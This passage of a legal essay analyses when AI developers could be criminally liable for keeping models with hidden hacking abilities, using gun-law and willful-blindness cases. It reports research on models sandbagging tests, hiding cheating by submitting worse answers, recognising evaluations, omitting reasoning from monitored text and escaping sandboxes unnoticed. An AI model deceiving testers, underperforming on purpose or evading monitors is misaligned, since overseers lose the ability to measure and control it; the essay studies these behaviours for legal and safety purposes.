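That other law is the Gun Control Act of 1968, which covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule treating some kits for building untraceable "ghost guns" at home as firearms. Manufacturers and hobbyists argued that the Act could not cover any kit, but the Supreme Court applied it to such kits in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

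Seven justices disagreed. Justice Gorsuch used the example of a pistol kit sold under the name "Buy Build Shoot." In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. The Act explicitly covers starter guns, which fire blanks at races. An earlier court had found that a person without special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour. The kit took no more time or skill, so it too was readily convertible. Gorsuch did not say how much work would be too much. He compared the question to asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed.

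Part of his reasoning would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. He thought people call an unfinished object a weapon when its intended function is clear, and the kit's name made its function clear. A writing and programming assistant has no such obvious purpose, even if a little further training would turn it into a burglar's tool. An AI statute could avoid the problem by saying "model" instead of "weapon," since nobody would dispute that the file is a model.

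Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately about what sellers had to know. He agreed that the line between covered and uncovered kits was not entirely clear and noted that violations could lead to prison. For most of the Act's duties, however, the government must prove that a person acted "willfully," which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. For the background-check duty, it must prove only that the person acted "knowingly," which generally means knowing the facts. Kavanaugh thought that prosecuting someone for violating that duty could raise a problem of fair notice if they did not know they were breaking the law. The government had told the Court that it would probably not bring such a case. An AI law that used "readily" could make a vague boundary less harsh in the same way, by punishing only developers who knew they had crossed it.

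A federal judge in Texas has since declared the 2022 rule unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026) reported that the judge found key provisions too vague. The challengers in *VanDerStok* had instead argued that the rule went beyond the statute. A law on models that could "readily" acquire an ability would invite both objections.

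### From the workbench to the training run

Each of the Sixth Circuit's eight factors has a rough counterpart in elicitation, though no court has drawn the comparison.

| Factor | Making a gun fire automatically | Making a model show an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours of work | Hours or weeks spent on prompts, tools and training |
| Ease | Difficulty of the work | Whether standard methods succeed or only long trial and error |
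| Expertise | A hobbyist or an expert gunsmith | A competent programmer or a specialist in training models |
| Equipment | Hand tools or a machine shop | One rented processor or a large computing cluster |
| Availability | Whether missing parts are on sale | Whether suitable training data and software are obtainable |
| Expense | Parts and labor | Computing, data and salaries |
| Extent of change | How much of the gun must change | Prompts alone, a little further training or a great deal |
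| Damage | Whether the work would ruin the gun | Whether the training would ruin the model's other skills |

The car and the skateboard suggest that courts would judge the effort relative to the size of the original project. Two weeks of further training might seem trivial compared with the months and enormous sums spent making the model. A court that reasoned this way could treat a great deal of elicitation as "ready."

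Courts would also have to decide whose expertise matters. The Sixth Circuit noted that an earlier Ninth Circuit decision had considered the gun owner's own skill at conversions. Applied to AI, that approach could make the same file illegal for a large developer, whose staff could bring out the ability in an afternoon, and legal for a hobbyist who would not know how. Courts would do better to ask what a reasonably skilled outsider could do with the model, because the danger comes from anyone who might obtain it.

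The analogy fails in a more basic way when nobody knows how to elicit the ability. A gunsmith knows how an automatic rifle works, so he can look at a semiautomatic and estimate the hours needed to convert it. A developer usually can't estimate how much work it would take to elicit an ability it has never seen. A failed attempt doesn't establish a minimum either, because a different method might succeed with a tenth of the work.

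A stored model also becomes easier to convert whenever someone publishes a better training technique, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A rifle can wear into an automatic, but only if its own parts change. New technology can affect guns to some extent too. Gorsuch noted that 3D printing and new plastics had made home gunmaking practical in a way it was not in 1968. But that change took decades, while a new elicitation method might appear within the six months of the example case.

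The date of the test therefore matters much more for models than for rifles. In the Ninth Circuit case, agents could examine a rifle after the seizure and learn what someone could have done with it before. Prosecutors who test a stored model a year later, with newer methods, learn what people can make it do now. To prove the earlier offense, they should have to use only methods available while the defendant had the model, and a statute could expressly require this.

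There is also no obvious stopping point. The ATF rule excluded raw castings and unmachined blocks, even if a well-equipped workshop could easily finish them. Many general-purpose models might learn to break into networks with enough data and further training. A law that ignored how much training they needed would cover nearly all of them, which is close to what Thomas feared for owners of semiautomatics.

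### Thorough tests, cheap tests and the same ignorance

If a court read the silent example law as the Supreme Court read the National Firearms Act in *Staples*, the careful developer in version 1 would not be guilty, because it did not know the model had the ability. The developer in version 2, which ran only cheap tests, would not be guilty either, because the rule in *Staples* depends on what a defendant knew, regardless of how good its tests were.

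The trial judge's instruction in *Staples* would instead let a jury convict both developers if both knew they had a powerful model of a type likely to attract regulation. The careful tests in version 1 would be no defense.

Changing the law to cover models that someone could "readily" make capable of intrusion would help the prosecution prove that the model met the definition. The outsiders used only modest training, so the model may well have met it throughout the six months, if their method already existed. But under *Staples* the prosecution should still have to prove that the developer knew how easily someone could bring the ability out. That would be very difficult in version 1, because the developer had tried some further training itself and failed. In version 2 the prosecutor could say that everyone in the industry knows further training makes models more capable. But that is knowledge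 about models in general, just as owners of semiautomatics know that people can convert them, and the *Staples* majority did not accept that sort of knowledge as a substitute for knowing about the gun in question.

The two developers would probably fare differently at trial. Jurors can infer knowledge from circumstances, and the test records in version 1 are good evidence that the developer really didn't know. In version 2, a prosecutor would ask why a company with the skill to train such a model had tested it so superficially. The company might have been saving money, or it might have preferred not to find out. Its choice would look more suspicious if better tests would likely have revealed the ability.

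## What testing can tell a developer about a model

Better tests in version 2 of the example case might have revealed the intrusion ability, or they might have found nothing, as the careful tests in version 1 did. The outcome would have depended on why the original tests missed the ability. Sometimes elicitation is weak because testers use poor prompts, few tools or no further training. Sometimes nobody has yet invented a method that would work, and sometimes the model is sandbagging. A developer can fix weak elicitation by spending more time and money, but it can't use a method that doesn't exist. Sandbagging falls between these two problems, since some countermeasures have worked in experiments.

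No court has decided what a clean capability test proves about a developer's state of mind. These experiments were about AI safety rather than criminal law, so any legal conclusion from their results is an inference.

### Weak elicitation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a test result can depend on elicitation. In one test, models rewrite code to make it run faster. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the code 190 times faster in Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act. In an experimental scaffold, the same model made the code 427 times faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours. A statute with a threshold of a 300-fold speedup would have covered this model, but a developer who tested it only in the standard scaffold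 would not have known that.

Developers sometimes miss a capability because of ordinary testing mistakes. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) when they could handle a million. It also found that it had marked some successful answers on a public hacking benchmark as failures. After fixing the token limit, Anthropic reran the Opus 4.6 tests and said its earlier conclusions stood. But it acknowledged that oversights it found late in its evaluation process had put it "at risk of underestimating model capabilities." Smaller developers presumably make such mistakes too.

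A model may also succeed so rarely that testers never see it happen. Opus 4.6 turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. If a model succeeds once in every 150 attempts, a tester who tries ten times will see only failures about 94 percent of the time.

A refusal can look like an inability. In one experiment behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models were asked to get out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without setting off an alarm. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, even though AISI was testing a pre-release version with the safeguards off. When the model did try, it got out of the least protected sandbox unnoticed 45 percent of the time. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have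 put that figure at roughly 16 percent, assuming the model refused about as often in that sandbox as in the others. To deal with this problem, Anthropic runs some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, after training away its tendency to refuse.

A developer can correct all of these problems with existing methods. It can try several scaffolds, repeat each test many times, check the grading and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The developer in version 2 did none of this and only asked plain questions.

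### Methods that arrive later

The scaffold that brought Opus 4.6 to 427 was still experimental, so a developer without access to it might have tested conscientiously and reported only 190. Scaffolds continue to improve. AISI's first trends report called them a key factor in advancing AI capabilities, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK.

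It is hard to say how much of the recent progress in hacking comes from better methods and how much from better models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models available by July 2025 and found that none had reached its early-warning line for cyber offense. Nine months later, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without help. Because that model was new, its abilities don't show that the 18 older models had undetected hacking abilities.

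If someone publishes a better elicitation method in the third month of the example case, the developer still has three months to use it. A test from the first month shows that the developer was careful then, but it is weaker evidence about whether a careful developer would still have been ignorant in the sixth. The dates in the test records therefore matter, including the date when each method became available.

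### Catching models that underperform

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, organized a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team took an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained versions of it to do badly on certain tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. The main contest had two sandbaggers and three decoys. The red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make it look suspicious without lowering its scores.

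The sandbagging models did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers developed this technique, called password-locking, in 2024. It lets the organizers measure what a model can do by entering the password. A 2025 follow-up, *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Better prompts still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered them on a programming task.

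Taylor and colleagues' blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase of the main contest. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for patterns in a network's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three decoys for sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, but it classified only two of the five correctly, which was still worse than chance.

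Recovering the ability worked much better than identifying the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. A developer worried about possession mainly needs to know what its model can do, which the developer can learn without proving that the model was sandbagging.

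The harmless models' higher scores make it unclear whether training reveals a skill or teaches it. One example seems far too little to teach a model to break into a hardened network. If a model could do so after seeing one example, it was most likely almost able to before.

The method is limited, however, because the example had to come from the same kind of test on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks did not reliably help, and neither did training the model to refuse less. A developer must therefore already suspect that the model has a particular ability before it can choose the right example, and the developer in the example case never set out to build a hacking tool. That developer would also need a worked example of a break-in. The blue team got its examples from a stronger model, but a developer whose own model is the strongest available would have to ask human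 experts.

Taylor and colleagues caution that testers may draw out a password-locked model's abilities more easily than those of a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. But they also note that people deliberately trained these models to deceive testers, which could make them harder to catch than models that picked up the behavior by accident. The experiment covered only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, so it doesn't establish a general detection rate.

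Some forms of sandbagging are much easier to undo. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) told the same Llama model to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its score fell from 58.6 percent to 15.6 percent. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use raised the score to about 51 percent, recovering 83 percent of the loss. Adjusting the model's internal activity recovered at most a quarter. The low score was itself a clue, because guessing among four options should get about 25 percent right. But this model was only following an instruction, and the models trained to sandbag in Taylor and colleagues' contest were harder to detect.

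### Models that suspect a test

In both experiments, people made the models underperform. There is much less evidence of models underperforming without anyone intending it, as in Version 5 of the example case.

Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities for signs of sandbagging or refusal. Researchers then read the 20 most suspicious transcripts or excerpts and classified one as possible sandbagging. In that case, the model had found the answers to a prediction task and used them to build unfairly accurate solutions, then submitted one of the less accurate ones because a perfect score might look like cheating. Anthropic did not consider this a central example of sandbagging, since the model was trying to hide its cheating and not its ability.

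One case in 1,000 is reassuring, but reading transcripts works only if the model writes down what it is doing, and models increasingly don't need to. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from the models AISI had tested before was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concluded that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

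Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Tests may be easy for models to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 94 percent of the prompts in one set of safety tests as looking like tests, but only 37 percent in another set.

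But a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily do worse on it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's purpose did. A false description of the purpose shifted their results in the opposite direction from a true one. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real use, which one would not expect from models trying to look good.

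Other findings suggest that awareness of being tested can matter more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment with a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic had linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complained that Anthropic had said very little about how this changed the model's behavior.

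All of these studies are about conduct, such as whether a model cheats or obeys a warning. A model that behaves better when watched hasn't necessarily hidden a hacking skill. In late 2026, a developer has good reason to expect its model to recognize many tests, but much weaker evidence that the model would deliberately fail them, which is called sandbagging. A careful developer should still check for sandbagging, but a court should probably ask for some evidence of it before accepting it as the explanation for a missed ability.

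### An ability nobody trained for

Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case of a model gaining a dangerous skill that its developer did not aim for. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic made the slightly narrower claim that it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, which it said had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In an outside test, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into usable attack tools and then combine those tools into a complete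 attack.

It is less clear that Anthropic noticed the model's cyber skills late. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, or whether it behaved as intended, before making it widely available to staff on February 24. The company announced the cyber skills six weeks later, on April 7. The DeepLearning.AI article describes security tests from about the last month of those six weeks, so some of the testing seems to have happened while employees were already using the model. But these dates don't show when anyone at Anthropic first recognized the skills, and six weeks is not a long time to investigate and report them.

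The same system card contains a smaller but clearer example of late recognition. Anthropic gave its models 50 categories of crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Its researchers were surprised that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after they removed the two most exploitable bugs. From a few transcripts, they guessed that the model had been identifying those two bugs as the most promising, failing to exploit them, and neglecting others it could exploit. Anthropic had already published a system card for Sonnet 4.6, so it was learning something new about a model it had already assessed, though it found a difference of degree rather than an entirely new skill.

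The Mythos case helps a prosecutor more than it helps the developer in the example case. The skills could arise without anyone aiming for them, but ordinary security testing found them. They were also a foreseeable next step. AISI, which tested the model, called it a step up at a time when AI cyber performance "was already rapidly improving." Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports skeptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Mythos was less exceptional than it first seemed, which would give other developers of advanced models more reason to look for the same skills.

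Even so, AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack *vulnerable* networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. The example law covers hardened networks, so Anthropic could not have known from those results alone that it had the forbidden kind of model.

### What a clean result is worth

A model is less likely to have an ability if testing doesn't find it. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10 percent chance that the model can break into hardened networks. If the tests catch this ability 80 percent of the time when it is there and never give a false positive, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent.

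If 100 of 1,000 such models have the ability and the tests catch it in 80, the other 20 pass, along with the 900 models that don't have it. So 20 of the 920 models with clean results have the ability, or about 2.2 percent. If the tests catch the ability only 40 percent of the time, 60 of the 960 models with clean results have it, or about 6.3 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance before testing that a model has the ability and *s* is the share of cases that the tests catch, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

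| Chance before testing | After clean tests that catch 80 percent | After clean tests that catch 40 percent | With no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.2 percent | 6.3 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 16.7 percent | 37.5 percent | 50 percent |

The lower row could describe a developer that has received a serious warning. Even after good tests, it would face a one-in-six chance that the model has the ability, higher than the chance for a developer that had no warning and did no testing. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often real tests catch a hidden hacking skill. Whether any of them amounts to the "high probability" that the law of willful blindness requires is a separate question.

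Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. Two independent rounds that each catch 40 percent of hidden capabilities would together catch 64 percent, so clean results from both would lower the chance that the model has the capability from 10 percent to about 3.8 percent. The second round adds almost nothing if both use the same poor prompts or the model sandbags in both. If a model sandbags perfectly, the tests catch nothing and the chance stays at 10 percent however many clean results the developer collects.

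Assuming no false alarms is reasonable for a break-in test, because a model that gets into the test network has shown that it can, unless someone left a shortcut. The same assumption would be bad for sandbagging tests, because three decoys were wrongly identified as sandbagging.

### What the developer knew and could have found out

A clean test result supports a developer's claim that it didn't know about an ability, but it doesn't show that the developer was certain the ability was absent. Someone who understood the tests would not have been certain. The developer in version 1 might reasonably have thought there was still a few percent chance that the model had the ability, but being aware of that small risk is far from knowing what the model could do.

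The developer in version 2 didn't know about the ability either, but it could have used better prompts, a scaffold and some further training. The outsiders in the example case used only modest training, so a competent developer that had tried something similar would have had a good chance of finding the ability, if it had thought to test for intrusion. After April 2026, the developer of an advanced general-purpose model would find it hard to argue that it had never thought of running such a test.

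How much testing is reasonable remains unsettled. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could evade monitoring, it said that a risk of sandbagging remained because it had not trained the model on those specific tasks. A developer accused of carelessness could cite that omission as evidence of what the best companies were doing at the time. But industry custom shouldn't settle whether the developer's testing was reasonable, particularly since Taylor and colleagues had recommended this kind of training in 2025.

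The defense in version 5 therefore depends on what the developer tried. If the developer only varied its prompts, a prosecutor could argue that a single training example might have revealed the model's full capability. If the developer trained the model on realistic break-ins and the model still failed, it is hard to see what else a reasonable developer could have done.

In version 3, the research matters mainly as evidence of what the developer would probably have found by testing. It matters least in version 4, where one team had already seen signs of the ability.

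## When someone who did not know is treated as knowing

A developer that never learned what its model could do might still be convicted under a law that requires knowledge, because courts can treat it as knowing in two ways. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Under rules of attribution, courts treat a company as knowing what certain people inside it know. Willful blindness matters most in version 3 of the example case, where the people in charge received a warning and chose not to test. Attribution matters most in version 4, where one team saw signs of the ability but the decision-makers never heard of them. No court has applied either doctrine to a trained model's hidden abilities, so any conclusion about developers is an inference from other kinds of cases.

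### A hidden compartment and a copied fryer

The leading American decision is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger named Ray offered to sell marijuana to Charles Jewell and a friend in a Tijuana bar. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right." Jewell accepted, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

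According to testimony that the Ninth Circuit summarized in its footnotes, Jewell thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He saw "a void" in the trunk but did not investigate it. He found nothing and assumed the border officers would find nothing either.

The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The appeals court approved this instruction nine to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain about. It was also thinking of drug couriers, many of whom can truthfully testify that they don't know what they are carrying.

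The majority and the dissent in *Jewell* both relied on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." Judge Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, objected that the jury instruction left out both parts of this definition. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package, and who decides to take it home without learning what is inside. The child has a conscious purpose not to find out, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that the package contains drugs.

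The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine 35 years later in a patent dispute, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had bought a French competitor's deep fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha's president knew that products for overseas markets usually carry no U.S. patent markings. The company then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer failed to find the competitor's patent and wrote a letter saying that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

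The Court held, by eight votes to one, that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Justice Alito's majority opinion rejected that test as too loose because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability and indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, and the Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability."

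Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented again. He argued that someone can think a fact highly probable, still conclude that it is false, and so not know it. He also objected that the Court appeared to endorse the doctrine for every federal crime requiring knowledge, without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) likewise noted that the ruling might reach all such crimes. Lower courts were already using the doctrine widely. Simons (2022) cites cases on foreign bribery, environmental crime, fraud and failure to pay child support, and expects the Supreme Court's endorsement to encourage more such cases.

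An AI developer could do what Pentalpha did. Suppose a developer is warned that its model may be able to break into computer systems, and it hires an outside firm to test for this. It doesn't tell the firm about the warning, and it provides only a version of the model that refuses hacking requests. The firm finds nothing. Like the lawyer's letter, the firm's report would be accurate about what it was given to examine, but a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the developer cared more about getting a clean result than about finding out what the model could do.

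The *Model Penal Code* and *Global-Tech* differ on whether deliberate avoidance is required, which could decide version 3. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the person actually believes the opposite. *Global-Tech* requires deliberate avoidance as well. The current model jury instruction in the western states, the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, combines the two by requiring both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance, and forbidding conviction if the defendant believed the fact was untrue or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

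That last phrase should protect most developers in version 2. A company that asked its model some plain questions, got poor answers and concluded that the model could not break into anything was careless, but it believed its conclusion. The result might change if the questions had turned up something odd, such as the model correctly describing each step of a break-in and lacking only the tools to carry it out. The developer would then have had a warning sign similar to the void in Jewell's trunk.

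### Whether skipping a test is a deliberate step

In version 3, the people in charge did nothing except decide not to run a test. American courts disagree about whether that sort of inaction counts as deliberate avoidance.

The Ninth Circuit (2017) upheld the conviction of a man who had brought methamphetamine over the border inside wheels of cheese, quoting its earlier statement that "[a] failure to investigate can be a deliberate action." In an unpublished ruling that set no precedent, the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could reasonably treat a man's failure to inquire as deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered him $200 to unload a boat, and he rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight. A witness said people in the van talked audibly about unloading marijuana during the ride.

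The Seventh Circuit required more in *United States v. Macias* (2015). Macias, who had a past conviction for conspiring to smuggle immigrants, ran a bus company and took payment for moving money to Mexico. He said he did not know the money came from drug sales. The trial judge gave the jury an "ostrich" instruction, which allowed it to infer knowledge from a strong suspicion and deliberate avoidance of the truth. The appeals court reversed his conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine because there was no evidence that he had done anything to avoid learning the truth. He might also have suspected a different crime, since his earlier conviction involved smuggling people.

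That possibility matters for AI because warnings about models often cover several dangers at once. A developer told that its model might help someone make a pathogen has learned nothing about whether the model can break into a network. If the developer then fails to test for intrusion, it is not avoiding confirming a suspicion.

Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, much would depend on what the developer normally does. A developer that has never tested any model for intrusion has merely continued not to look. But if it tests all its other models and leaves this one off the schedule after receiving a warning, a jury could find that it changed its behavior to avoid a result. A jury could find the same if the developer cancels a planned test, tells its staff not to put their worries in writing, or deletes transcripts. The minutes of the meeting at which the people in charge "chose not to test"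 would probably be the most important document in the trial.

A defense lawyer could point out that Jewell needed only a minute or two to examine the void in the trunk, whereas testing a model takes skilled people, computing power and a realistic target network, and may still fail to reveal the ability. Courts should be slow to say that a company "avoided" knowledge by declining to start a research project with an uncertain outcome. But in the example case, the outsiders revealed the ability with only a modest amount of further training. If people at the company knew that a test of that size would probably settle the question, their decision not to run it looks much more like Jewell's decision not to look.

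### How probable, and for which model

To be treated as knowing, the people in charge must also have believed, because of the warning in version 3, that the ability was highly probable. Courts have not put a number on "highly probable." The one-in-six chance that might remain after a serious warning and good tests would be hard to call high, and the even chance before those tests would be debatable.

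Jewell knew facts about one particular car. The man who supplied it had just offered him marijuana, Jewell's friend would not drive it, and its trunk had an unexplained space. According to the court, a jury could have found that these facts made the presence of marijuana virtually certain. If Jewell had known only that smugglers often use cars, the case against him would have been very weak.

Most public warnings about advanced AI are similarly general. A developer that reads in a government report that models are getting better at hacking still doesn't know whether its own model can break into a hardened network. But if published tests showed that nine out of ten comparable models had the ability, a developer that accepted those results would have to think its own model probably had it too, unless it knew of some relevant difference. So as an ability spreads through the industry, the same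 general warning becomes better evidence about each model, and ignoring it becomes harder to defend.

Two cases in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* suggest how much specific warnings matter, although willful blindness was not the deciding issue in either. In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal internet pharmacies despite several notices from regulators and Congress. They dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. In the other case, Marjorie Knoller of California kept two large dogs that killed a neighbor. People had warned her about those particular dogs, which had been out of control or threatening about 30 times. A jury convicted her on every count, including second-degree murder,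 although the higher courts later disagreed about the mental state that murder required.

A developer could compare itself to FedEx if it had read official reports about the dangers of AI but had never heard from a regulator about its own model. The comparison would be much less persuasive if its staff or customers had repeatedly reported suspicious behavior by that model.

Many warnings will fall between these two extremes, giving a developer reason to think the risk is substantial but not that the ability is highly probable. Under *Global-Tech*, a developer that ignored such a warning would be reckless at most. If a court read the silent example law as the *Model Penal Code* recommends, recklessness would be enough to convict, and the prosecutor in version 3 would not need to prove willful blindness. If the court followed *Staples* and required knowledge of the ability, the strength of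 the warning could decide the case.

Suppose an outside researcher had sent the developer a recording of the model breaking into a well-defended test network, and the executives decided not to repeat the experiment. Under the *Model Penal Code* they would count as knowing, unless they honestly believed the recording was misleading. The Ninth Circuit would probably let a jury convict. The Seventh Circuit would want evidence of more than a failure to follow up. If the only warning had been an employee's hunch, the developer should win under any of these tests.

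### Good reasons for not looking

The usual justification for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that people who avoid the truth are as much to blame as people who know it. In a 1994 article that Kennedy cited in *Global-Tech*, Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued that this is not always true. They also argued that even equal blame would not justify convicting someone under a statute that uses the word "knowingly," because courts may punish only what the legislature has forbidden. Kennedy had made the second argument himself in *Jewell*.

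In the 2019 book *Criminally Ignorant*, Alex Sarch defends a narrower version of the equal-blame claim, in which willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge when the person has breached a sufficiently serious duty to find out. This version seems to fit AI developers better than the blanket claim. A company that has made a powerful model and is in the best position to examine it plausibly has a strong duty to investigate a credible warning, much stronger than that of a hobbyist who downloads a copy.

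Deborah Hellman asks why the person remained ignorant. Kennedy used an example from this debate, a defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client's testimony is false. He doubted that such a lawyer is obviously as culpable as one who knowingly presents a lie, since a lawyer may have a good professional reason not to ask. The Ninth Circuit's commentary on its jury instruction leaves some room for such reasons. It discusses *United States v. Heredia* (2007), in which a driver said she began to suspect there were drugs in the car only when it was no longer safe to pull over. The court said the trial judge could have told the jury that failing to investigate because of safety concerns was not deliberate avoidance, but was not required to. It also held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense later.

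A developer could also have a safety reason not to test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which models broke into real companies' systems because the supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet. A small developer that could not build a secure test network might reasonably decide that testing for a capability was more dangerous than not knowing whether the model had it.

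But that would explain only why the developer didn't test, and the offense in the example case is keeping the model. Kennedy also drew this distinction, and suggested that what matters may be whether the conduct was justified, whatever the reason for the ignorance. A developer with a serious warning and no safe way to test could apply for a license, ask a better-equipped laboratory to test the model, or delete it. If it did none of these, the danger of testing would be a rather weak excuse for keeping the model.

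### A looser definition for exporters

A legislature that wanted to avoid these arguments could write its own definition of knowledge, as the U.S. Commerce Department has done in its export regulations. The department's definition includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The definition also covers related phrases such as "reason to know."

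This standard is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s but easier for the government to meet than *Global-Tech*'s. The government can prove awareness by showing that someone avoided facts or disregarded facts they already had, so avoidance is not a separate requirement. In its guidance, the department tells exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them, and says that a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes a violation worse. When there are no warning signs, though, exporters generally have no duty to investigate what their customers tell them.

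Someone who avoids a criminal conviction can still be penalized. The Export Law Blog turned *Macias* into a fable about an Australian who sells cattle prods to Iran. He escapes conviction because he only ignored red flags, but the export agency then fines him $250,000 and bans him from exporting for thirty years.

An AI law with this definition would make version 3 much easier to prosecute. The government could argue that the developer consciously disregarded the warning, without proving that anyone took active steps to remain ignorant. It would still have to show that the warning implied a high probability. The definition would make little difference in version 1, because a developer that tested thoroughly and found nothing did not disregard any facts it had.

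### Whose knowledge is the company's

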